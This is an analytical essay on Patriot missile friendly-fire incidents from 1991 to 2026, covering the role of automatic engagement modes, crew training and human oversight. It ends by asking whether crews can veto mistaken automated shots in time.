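That first engagement may not have involved a Scud. On January 18, 1991, a battery near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, launched its missiles in what looked like the first wartime intercept of a ballistic missile, and an Army document from the time recorded one Scud intercepted. But according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, the launches that day were reactions to false targets, and the first real missile attack in that theater came two days later. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* also says there was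 no missile. Soldiers who knew of the engagements believed at the time that they were under attack, and most reports did not correct the mistake until after the war.

The Department of Defense also states that soldiers in the Patriot units had no role in the decisions to fire. The units later changed to a manual mode so that operators could decide whether to fire, presumably because of the false targets. So the Army had evidence that automatic mode could fire at false targets well before it instructed battalions, in its 1997 manual, to use that mode against ballistic missiles.

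Friendly aircraft also had some close calls, though the evidence is thin. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses and attributes them to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) describes friendly electronic warfare aircraft that tested their equipment as they flew north and triggered a hostile response from nearby Patriots, which did not shoot any down. Neither account gives a date or a unit.

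The number of Scuds that Patriot hit is still disputed. The military and Raytheon, which makes Patriot, claimed success rates of up to 80 percent. Congress's General Accounting Office later credited Patriot with no more than four of 47 Scuds, or 9 percent. Both figures come from NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a 2004 news report. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, reviewed the argument, which was mainly between two Army studies and two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Army's belief that Patriot had worked mattered more to the choice of engagement mode than the true figure did.

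### Trust without question

Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, grew complacent, and began to rely on automatic mode more than the system warranted. He is not a neutral witness, since he had opposed using automatic mode against aircraft from the start, but the Army's own investigators reached similar conclusions after 2003. Their reports are classified, but Hawley (2007) quotes some of the unclassified wording in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting systems to the people who use them.

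According to Hawley, Patriot's culture emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and operator training and written procedures did not cover the test results. Crews could therefore still believe that Patriot would never mistake an aircraft for a missile.

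Training did little to prepare Patriot crews to question what was on the screen. The investigators criticized "rote drills", which taught crews to carry out a sequence quickly and correctly. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at both battery and battalion level. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

### False missiles before the invasion

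The coalition took about 60 Patriot batteries to the war, up to 40 of them American, to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. Friendly aircraft therefore depended mostly on correct classification for protection, because if the software misclassified one as a missile, the crew had permission to shoot.

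Patriot's software was already mistaking aircraft for ballistic missiles before the fighting began. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, was living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. His *Blue On Blue* (2004) describes soldiers in the battalion's operations center watching what their displays showed as an incoming ballistic missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and yelled, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

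More often the displays showed missiles that did not exist. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice recognizing them. A battery in Jordan had seen the same problem earlier, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, nobody passed this on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. CBS News cites an Army report that the problem occurred at various Patriot sites in the theater.

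Riggs saw some of this himself, but for events after he left the battalion he relied on unnamed Army sources, who were not always right. They told him, for instance, that the Tornado had appeared on the radar as a cruise missile, which does not match the official findings.

### The Tornado

A Royal Air Force Tornado, the second aircraft of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

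The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The software classified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending toward an airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

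The Tornado's IFF did not respond to a query. The crew may have taken this as confirmation that the track was hostile, but the missing reply was already one of the reasons for the track's classification, so it was not independent evidence.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The board found that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, deliberately or by accident, although news accounts, as Riggs notes, reported that the airmen had failed to turn it on.

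The battery's Mode 4 IFF equipment worked, but the battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Having them would have helped only if the Tornado could still respond in Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled every mode at once.

The crew also lacked most of the information that could have corrected the mistake. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had no data link of its own and reached its battalion by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

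The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to engage early, and its training had covered generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. FlightGlobal, citing the US investigation, reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and hit the Tornado at a range of 25 kilometers. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives a longer time of three minutes from classification to destruction. The missile's flight would explain only a small part of the difference, so the two figures may start from different moments.

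The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for their return. Whoever wrote those procedures had not taken the Patriot positions into account. The crew did not use the separate procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF because they did not know theirs had failed.

The American and British investigations emphasized different causes. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and had not been negligent. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing guidance and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures.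 The British list is more convincing because aircraft lose their IFF in every war, and a defense that depends on every transponder working will eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft.

### Did the crew choose to fire at the Tornado?

Scharre's *Army of None* tells the story as one person's decision. A 22-year-old second lieutenant, just out of training, asked other Patriot units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, though their radars may not have been positioned to see it, and the lieutenant decided to fire. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode and treats both shootdowns as accidents that had been likely since crews first switched to it.

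| Source | How the shot happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | The crew had about a minute to decide and "launched the missile" | The engagement mode |
| American Forces Press Service, on the US findings | The crew "fired in perceived self-defense" | The engagement mode |
| Defense Science Board | Patriot's operating protocol in the war was "largely automatic" | Whether this applied to this battery and this kind of target |
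| Hawley | Imprudent use of automatic mode contributed to both shootdowns | The mode of this battery |
| Scharre | A lieutenant weighed the evidence and decided to fire | How the order reached the launcher |

The official reports support Scharre's version. The British board's remark about what would have happened if the crew "had delayed firing" makes most sense if someone had to act to fire, since in automatic mode the crew could not have delayed the shot by waiting.

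Still, neither government named the mode in its published findings, and one detail in Scharre's own account suggests otherwise. He writes that after the Tornado was lost, the Army ordered Patriot units to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles, which it would have had little reason to do if every battery had already been using it. This battery was more likely in semi-automatic mode, but the public evidence does not prove it.

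Hawley's argument depends less on the answer than it seems to, because he objects to crews having learned to accept whatever the software displayed. He accepts that the Tornado engagement was permissible self-defense and that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. A lieutenant who presses the switch because the screen shows a missile has made a decision, but it rests almost entirely on the software's classification.

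### The F-16 that fired first

On March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 detected that a ground radar had locked onto the aircraft. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile disabled the radar but hurt nobody.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times for *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the F-16 pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one and "did the right thing." He expected investigators to look closely at Patriot's automated mode, in which the radar might lock onto a target without an operator. StrategyPage reported within days that Patriot had labeled the F-16 hostile but had not launched. No official finding on the battery's settings is public, so the role of automation in this incident is a guess.

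The Air Force maintained that the pilot did not know the radar was American. An article by Trench Art, a website on military affairs, quotes another pilot, who flew an F-16, as saying that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis" and now had one fewer radar to do it with. The article draws on *The Unseen War*, Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, which reports that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater danger to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. When a Patriot radar locked on, the pilots dropped chaff to confuse it, maneuvered hard, and called radar planes to get the battery to stop.

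Patriot crews therefore did have reason to fear anti-radiation missiles fired by their own side. The pilots' fear could also have made misidentification more likely, because an aircraft that turns hard after a radar locks onto it may look less like a friendly flight on its way home.

### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White was one of the pilots who knew about the danger. In an email home quoted by UPI (2003), he described the "airborne highways" that kept aircraft from colliding and steered them clear of Patriot batteries. Just after midnight on April 2, he was following another F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala when two Patriot missiles destroyed his F/A-18. The lead aircraft returned safely.

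US Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its conclusions. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command post, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops the battery was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile."

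The three matching reports were probably not independent, so they were weaker evidence than they seemed. All three came from the same type of system, and the units ran similar software and exchanged tracks. If nearby Patriot radars were interfering with each other, as Hawley's and Scharre's accounts suggest, the same interference could have misled two of them at once. Riggs reports that the symbol on the second battery's screen indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and that the projected impact point was the battery's own position.

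The battalion's tactical director then ordered the launchers off standby, saying "Bring your launchers to ready," and the system fired. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

The Washington Post reported instead that the command post "ordered that two missiles be launched." But according to the official summary, as reproduced by NBC News Clone, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and two interceptors then launched, which fits Hawley's version. The summary adds that soldiers violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status" but doesn't specify which ones. A news report could easily confuse a change of launcher status with an order to fire, and the two had the same effect that night because the battery was in automatic.

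It is also uncertain what Patriot was shooting at. In the official account and Hawley's 2007 report, the software misclassified White's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The PAC-3 interceptors flew to the false track's position, switched on their radar seekers, and detected White's aircraft nearby. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. A valid IFF reply or a check of the aircraft's speed might have saved it if the software had misclassified it. But if the track was false, the crew could have destroyed White's aircraft even if it was correctly labeled on the same screen.

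Riggs gives some support to the second explanation, a false track. His sources said the battalion's command post saw two objects, the supposed missile and another track that the system labeled unknown. A false track seems the better explanation because it accounts for the second object, but it may never be possible to confirm this. The battalion's electronic data recorders were not working, which makes it nearly impossible to reconstruct the tracks as Fogarty's team did for Vincennes.

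According to Riggs, the crew could have checked the track by pressing one tab on the console, which would have displayed more data, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone could look. About 100 miles to the south, another battery in the same battalion had more time. The lead F/A-18 had just changed on its screen from an unknown track to a ballistic missile, and the battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited, examined the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the battalion and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back.

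If these stories are accurate, crews could catch the error when they had time and a reason for suspicion. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. White's father, citing Navy officials, said the missiles hit less than ten seconds after the pilot saw them launch. In that time the tactical director would have had to realize that the launchers had fired, doubt a track that two batteries had confirmed, and order the abort. Hawley is right that this was too much to ask. Central Command ultimately decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

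### Two in 11, or two in 41,000

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The general in charge of the Army's air defense center considered this 18 percent fratricide rate unacceptable. Adding the F-16 incident would raise the rate to three in 12, or 25 percent, but Patriot did not fire in that case. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), and Patriot shot down about one in 20,500.

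Both rates are correct, and they answer different questions. The first is the chance that a Patriot engagement was aimed at a friend, and the second is the chance that a friendly flight ended with a Patriot missile. The share of engagements depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires:

*fratricide share = friendly aircraft engaged ÷ (friendly aircraft engaged + enemy missiles engaged)*

The first row below is what happened, and the other two are invented:

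| | Friendly aircraft engaged | Enemy missiles engaged | Share of engagements | Share of sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2003 war | 2 | 9 | 18% | 1 in 20,500 |
| Ten times as many enemy missiles | 2 | 90 | 2% | 1 in 20,500 |
| No enemy missiles | 2 | 0 | 100% | 1 in 20,500 |

The number of Patriot's mistakes is the same in every row. The 18 percent rate is so high partly because Iraq gave the batteries few real targets. Patriot engaged nine missiles, and the crews let another six land where there was nothing to defend, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. There were also too few engagements to estimate the rate precisely. If each one is treated as an independent trial, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

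The figure of one in 20,500 is misleading in the opposite direction, because it includes flights that were never at risk. Many must have stayed out of range of any Patriot battery. The 41,000 sorties also cover 30 days, but Patriot launched nothing after April 2, when the Air Force took away its authority to fire without specific permission. If the flights were spread evenly over the month, about 19,000 took place in the two weeks when Patriot was still firing, which makes the rate for that period closer to one in 10,000, though neither rate includes near misses.

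The Defense Science Board noted that with so many aircraft in the air and about 60 batteries in operation, Patriot radars potentially observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown. Friendly flights outnumbered the missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even if a classifier is nearly always right about aircraft, a worrying share of the targets it labels as missiles can be aircraft, and the crew has no direct way of telling which ones are.

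### The inquiries and the 1992 warning

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success", since the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and none of those caused damage or casualties. It found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly fire, but it identified three shortfalls.

The first problem was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly," as it had in many exercises before the war. The panel was puzzled that nobody had ever found the will to fix it. The second problem was the weak exchange of information between Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone." That isolation fits the Tornado case well but the F/A-18 case poorly, because in the latter two batteries and a command post were connected well enough to reinforce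 each other's mistake.

The third shortfall was how the Army operated Patriot. The Defense Science Board described a largely automatic protocol and operators trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but not a month with nine missile engagements and 41,000 friendly flights. This is the most important of the three findings because even with better IFF and better links, some false missiles would still appear on the screen, and the crew's response would depend on its habits.

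Hawley had made much the same argument to the Army in 1992. While working on a project at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defense, he read the research on how people supervise automated systems and became convinced that the Army would have problems if it kept using Patriot in automatic as it had in the Gulf War. He told the people who developed the system and its training, but in his words "got nowhere". He also made the argument in a working paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, which was not published until 2005.

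In 2004 Hawley gave the old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later, one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley is the only source for that conversation, and the praise is surely too generous, since a general paper on people and automation could hardly have predicted missing Mode 1 codes or interference between radars. Hawley himself claims only that researchers in his field can predict what kinds of errors will happen, but not when or how many. The Army also had a more specific warning before the war, from operational tests in which Patriot had misclassified tracks.

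## What changed after 2003, and how has Patriot been used since?

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defense center, asked the Army Research Laboratory what had gone wrong in Iraq and how to prevent a repeat. Hawley worked at the laboratory and led the Army's effort to make Patriot crews more vigilant. His 2017 account covers what the Army changed and what it did not change, so he was partly judging how well the Army had followed his advice.

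### The reforms, and what Hawley still saw in 2017

Perhaps the most important change, in Hawley's view, was in attitude, as the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch, though Hawley does not describe the new steps. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. The crew that shot down White's F/A-18 could reportedly have made such a check by pressing one tab.

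The Air Force went further after the F/A-18 shootdown, allowing Patriot to fire only with specific authorization, even in self-defense. Under that rule, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed permission to fire. Hawley objects that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can request permission, so the rule "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested in that war. Similar restrictions were still in place in January 2017.

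Asking a higher headquarters also helps only if the people there know something the crew does not. Air Force controllers may well know where friendly aircraft are, but in the F/A-18 case, the battalion's command post saw the same apparent missile on its screen as the batteries did.

Hawley lists at least as many things that had not changed. The Army had not substantially lengthened training for individuals or units, and he thought it was still too short for such a complex job. The Army had added most of the new material to old courses and had not adopted the new approaches to training that researchers recommended. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient at running an air battle. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when a test departed from its script and crews met situations they had not trained for.

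The test results are the most worrying, because they suggest that the reforms had not fixed the original problem. But good tests try to provoke mistakes, and Hawley gives no numbers and names no tests, so it is impossible to tell whether the errors had become rarer.

Some units may also have seen crew turnover as a problem. In an undated article from AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, a Patriot crew member named Corporal Cox credits part of the crew's success to keeping the same three people together. The crew also practices often on a trainer that simulates air battles. This one remark does not show that the Army changed its personnel practices.

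### Has the Army given up automatic mode?

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (August 2026) reported that the Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past fratricide, although the system still has it. If this is right, the Army has reversed its 1997 instruction to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode, and a person ordered every shot US Patriot crews fired under the new policy.

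The claim warrants caution. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) attributes its description of the system to Janes, a defense intelligence company, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, rather than to the Army. CRS gives no date for the change and does not distinguish between aircraft and ballistic missiles. Even Hawley wrote in 2017 that a high level of automation was clearly necessary against a large ballistic missile attack. The Army's 2020 manual still included the "engage hold" order for systems in automatic mode.

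The claim that the Army dropped automatic mode after 2020 may be true, or it may be only about aircraft. It is plausible for aircraft, but for ballistic missiles it needs better support than one sentence from secondary sources.

Even if the claim is entirely true, a crew would still depend heavily on the software, which classifies and identifies tracks in semi-automatic mode too.

### Ukraine: ten seconds to act

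Ukrainian crews have used Patriot against Russian missiles since the spring of 2023. Santora reports that one soldier, Volodymyr, took a 10-week course at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, followed by two more weeks of training. He had already operated the S-300, a Soviet-era air defense system.

Another operator, Dmytro, had worked in information technology until Ukraine mobilized him in October 2022. On May 4, 2023, during his first combat shift, his crew shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian missile that Moscow had called unstoppable. The screen showed a ballistic missile, and the crew took it for an Iskander, a more common Russian type, he recalls in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian Air Force releases video of programmer who downed first Kinzhal missile* (2025). They learned it was a Kinzhal only from the fragments. The mistake was harmless because the crew would have fired at either missile. In 2003 the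 software misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles, so crews had less margin for error.

In hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile*, Dmytro says the crew has no more than ten seconds after a warning to turn on the radar, switch it to search for ballistic missiles, find the target and act. "Sometimes we launch as soon as the system locks on," he said, leaving "maybe one second to think." The search mode he mentions presumably determines where and how the radar searches, not whether the crew or the system fires.

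Dmytro does not name the engagement mode. "We launch" suggests semi-automatic mode, in which an operator presses ENGAGE, but a soldier could also say it when the system fires by itself. The difference may also matter less against ballistic missiles than against aircraft, because an operator with one second to think can confirm that the screen shows a ballistic missile but can hardly check whether that identification is correct.

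Dmytro says that drilling his actions "to muscle memory" in the United States helped on his first night, although the Army's investigators had criticized that kind of drill after 2003. Real missiles were still faster than simulated ones, and he needed about a year of combat shifts to feel confident. That fits Hawley's view that expertise takes long practice with hard cases. A peacetime crew that changes jobs every few years might never get that practice.

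The raid on Kyiv on May 16, 2023, was close to the situation for which the Army originally wanted automatic fire. Colonel Serhiy Yaremenko, the brigade's commander, says in Babel's *The commander of the anti-aircraft brigade told how on May 16 Patriot* that sixteen ballistic targets arrived almost at once from different directions, most of them aimed at the Patriot system. Russia also sent drones and cruise missiles. Modern War Institute's *Hypersonic Hype* calls a saturation attack Patriot's worst case and considers the defense that night more impressive than the first interception of a Kinzhal.

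If a single operator had to approve all 16 shots and took three seconds over each, the last approval would come after 48 seconds. That would be far too late if crews had only about ten seconds to respond to each missile. The crews could have used automatic mode, split the targets between several operators or batteries, or approved shots almost without thinking. Yaremenko's praise for his soldiers' endurance is consistent with any of these explanations.

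To save missiles, Ukrainian crews have also departed from the written guidance. In Ukrainska Pravda's *One missile per target* (2026), a commander named Oleksandr says they destroy targets with one missile even where the engagement rules provide for two to four. The crews' decision to fire fewer missiles does not show which mode they use, because they might carry it out shot by shot or through a setting made beforehand.

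Dmytro's unit saves its missiles for ballistic targets and leaves the slower Shahed drones to mobile teams with other weapons. This probably also makes mistakes less likely, because a drone is easier to confuse with an aircraft than a ballistic missile is.

### Al Udeid and the war with Iran

On June 23, 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, a large air base in Qatar that US forces use. US Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) credits a "rapid and coordinated response" by the two countries.

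General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later asked reporters to imagine being the tactical director, a first lieutenant of 25 or 26. "You, at that age, are the sole person responsible to defend this base," he said, as quoted in Fox News' *Joint Chiefs chair Dan Caine spotlights 44 heroes who defended US base* (2025). The officer who ordered the launchers to ready in 2003 was also a tactical director.

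Caine's description is hard to reconcile with a rule that the Air Force must approve every shot. Commanders may have delegated in advance the authority to engage ballistic missiles, as the Army's 2020 manual allows. But Caine was praising a crew, not explaining the rules of engagement, and his words fit either engagement mode.

The war that began on February 28, 2026, put far more pressure on US crews. The Army command responsible for air defense in the Middle East had shot down more than 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones over 14 months, according to Aviation Week's *US Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts*. That total covers the whole command, so it may include targets shot down by systems other than Patriot. The command's chief warrant officer, Noel Del Real, said that soldiers who accept that they are a target "go into this high-vigilance, high-focus mode", referring to their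 state of mind rather than an operating mode of the weapon.

David Shank, a retired colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion in the region in 2013, came closer to describing who decides. In TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages* (2026), he said that investigators studying a possible failure by THAAD, the Army's longer-range system, would look at the network, the radars and then "the human in the loop", a decision maker who directs a lower unit to engage a specific target.

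This sounds like centralized control, in which a headquarters authorizes each engagement. It is weaker evidence about the mode, because a battery with permission to engage one track could fire in semi-automatic mode, or let the system fire automatically while the crew blocks engagement of all other tracks. Shank was also speaking in general terms, after he had left the Army.

He added that US crews do not intercept missiles heading for empty desert. This saves interceptors, whose limited supply worried him. A commander can make that choice in advance by deciding which places the battery defends.

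### Kuwait: blaming Patriot before the facts were in

At about 7 a.m. on March 2, 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean ground-based missiles or fighter jets. Kuwait has Patriot batteries, and rumors soon spread that a ground-based system was responsible.

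People who follow military aviation soon dropped the rumor. On March 3 The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Its three sources were familiar with the initial reports of the incident, according to TWZ's summary of the story (2026). Separate sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

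The physical evidence also points to a fighter. One jet had lost both tail fins, and everyone survived, which suggests small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind rather than a large missile from the ground. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video that seems genuine and shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable, but not three.

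Yet on March 5, two days after the first reports about the fighter, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said "the general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. The article mentioned the Journal's report and allowed for human error. It also noted that an F-15 looks very different on radar from a ballistic missile, so it was unclear why the software would confuse them. That was a good reason to doubt that Patriot was responsible, but the article still used the incident as a warning about automated weapons.

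The suspicion was understandable because Patriot had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Aegis was also suspected at first in 1988, before investigators blamed the crew of Vincennes. If the reports about Kuwait are right, the case is almost the opposite of an automation failure, because a pilot within sight of the aircraft pressed the trigger three times.

The fighter is the best-supported explanation for the loss of the three jets, but no final official finding has confirmed it. In September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cited Congressional Research Service data that list the jets as lost to friendly fire. In December, *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses, but gave no investigation's conclusion about the weapon.

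Abraham counts at least four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the war. The fourth, an F-16, went down on December 4 after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to a CENTCOM statement quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). If a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es, Patriot caused none of the four losses.

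That record is much better than the one from 2003, when two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, and it is some evidence against Hawley's pessimism. It does not show which reform worked, because better training, tighter control of engagement authority and less use of automatic mode could each have helped. Lists of lost aircraft also leave out near misses.

### Bahrain: a Patriot over a neighborhood

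A week after the losses over Kuwait, Patriot was involved in an accident or a badly judged shot in Bahrain. Before dawn on March 9, 2026, an explosion injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes in the Mahazza neighborhood on the island of Sitra. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone, and CENTCOM called reports of a failed Patriot a lie.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies came to a different conclusion. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) assessed with "moderate-to-high confidence" that a US-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighborhood, and believed that its low-altitude explosion had caused most of the damage. A video filmed about a kilometer from a Patriot site shows a missile flying low toward the horizon and disappearing behind a building, followed by a flash 1.3 seconds later. The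 smoke trail of an earlier interceptor is much steeper.

The researchers linked the site to the United States because a battery had been there since at least 2009, and Bahrain received its own Patriots only in 2024. The site also has unpaved roads and no permanent buildings, like a US site in Qatar but unlike the two Bahraini sites.

The sound on the video gives a rough check on the location. The clip ends 19 seconds after the flash, before any explosion is audible. Sound travels about 343 meters per second, so the blast must have been more than about 6.5 kilometers away. Sound from the damaged homes, 7.4 kilometers away, would have taken nearly 22 seconds to arrive. The clip is therefore consistent with a blast at the homes, but it sets only a minimum distance.

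When Reuters asked Bahrain's government about the analysis, it acknowledged for the first time that a Patriot was involved in the blast. It maintained that the missile had hit an Iranian drone in midair, denied any malfunction, and would not say whose missile it was, according to *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Dawn.

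A Patriot's presence is no longer seriously in doubt, but it is still unclear whether a drone was there. Lewis and colleagues thought a hit on a drone less likely, partly because they found no drone debris. The lack of debris is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither they nor Reuters could obtain images of identifiable missile fragments either, and Bahrain had arrested people for posting videos of attacks. In July, Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, still graded the incident "contested" and listed no US assessment of it.

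None of this shows whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode, and the mode may not have mattered. If the missile malfunctioned after launch, it would have done so whether the crew or the software had ordered the shot. If the crew or the software instead aimed low to hit a drone, the problem was the choice to intercept it over people's homes, which Lewis and colleagues said would have been irresponsible. Under the 1987 rules, a track's eligibility for automatic fire depended on its identity and the weapons control status, not on whether people lived below. A person would have had to consider the danger to people below when setting up the defense or before the shot.

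### IBCS: a wider view for the crew

The Army's newer Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is meant to connect radars and launchers that used to work mainly within their own battery. A crew can then see a combined picture from several sensors, and a launcher can use data from another unit's radar. Shank did not name IBCS but explained that if a battery loses its radar, another one close enough can do the sensing for it, and the Army has spent about ten years testing ways to launch and guide missiles with data from a distant radar.

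The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link of its own and would have gained a great deal from such a network. The benefit is less certain in a case like the F/A-18's, because a network can also spread a false track to every crew on it.

IBCS can also change who decides to fire, since a commander far from the launcher could see the target and choose which unit should engage it. The Army would still have to determine, through engagement authority and the choice of mode, whether that commander must approve each shot or only has the chance to stop it.

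The Congressional Research Service puts the price of a four-battery Patriot battalion with IBCS and a new radar at about $1.8 billion. The Army now plans to add three Patriot battalions, one a year from fiscal 2029 to 2031.

Patriot and Aegis are also beginning to overlap. The Navy reportedly plans to put the newest PAC-3 missile on some Aegis destroyers, and its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, expects a first test on land in early 2027 and initial service in 2028. On a destroyer, the captain's doctrine statements would presumably control the missile's firing, rather than the two-position switch used in an Army battery.

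## Can a crew watching an automatic system stop a mistake in time?

A crew can stop a mistaken shot if it has a reason to doubt the system, a separate source of information, and enough time to use it. The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 each lacked at least one of these. Research on automation suggests that people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, so the shootdowns were probably not just bad luck. It is less clear how much training and better design can help.

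### What a veto takes

To veto a mistaken shot, the crew must notice the track, suspect that the system has mislabeled it, find evidence unaffected by the same error, and act before the missile hits. If any step fails, the shot goes ahead. A crew that succeeded at each step 80 percent of the time would complete all four only about 41 percent of the time, assuming the steps were independent.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, which must be accessible, observable and timely. Patriot's console has not always met those conditions. The 1987 system displayed an identity label without showing any uncertainty in the score behind it. In 2003, operators reportedly had no time to open the extra data that might have saved the F/A-18.

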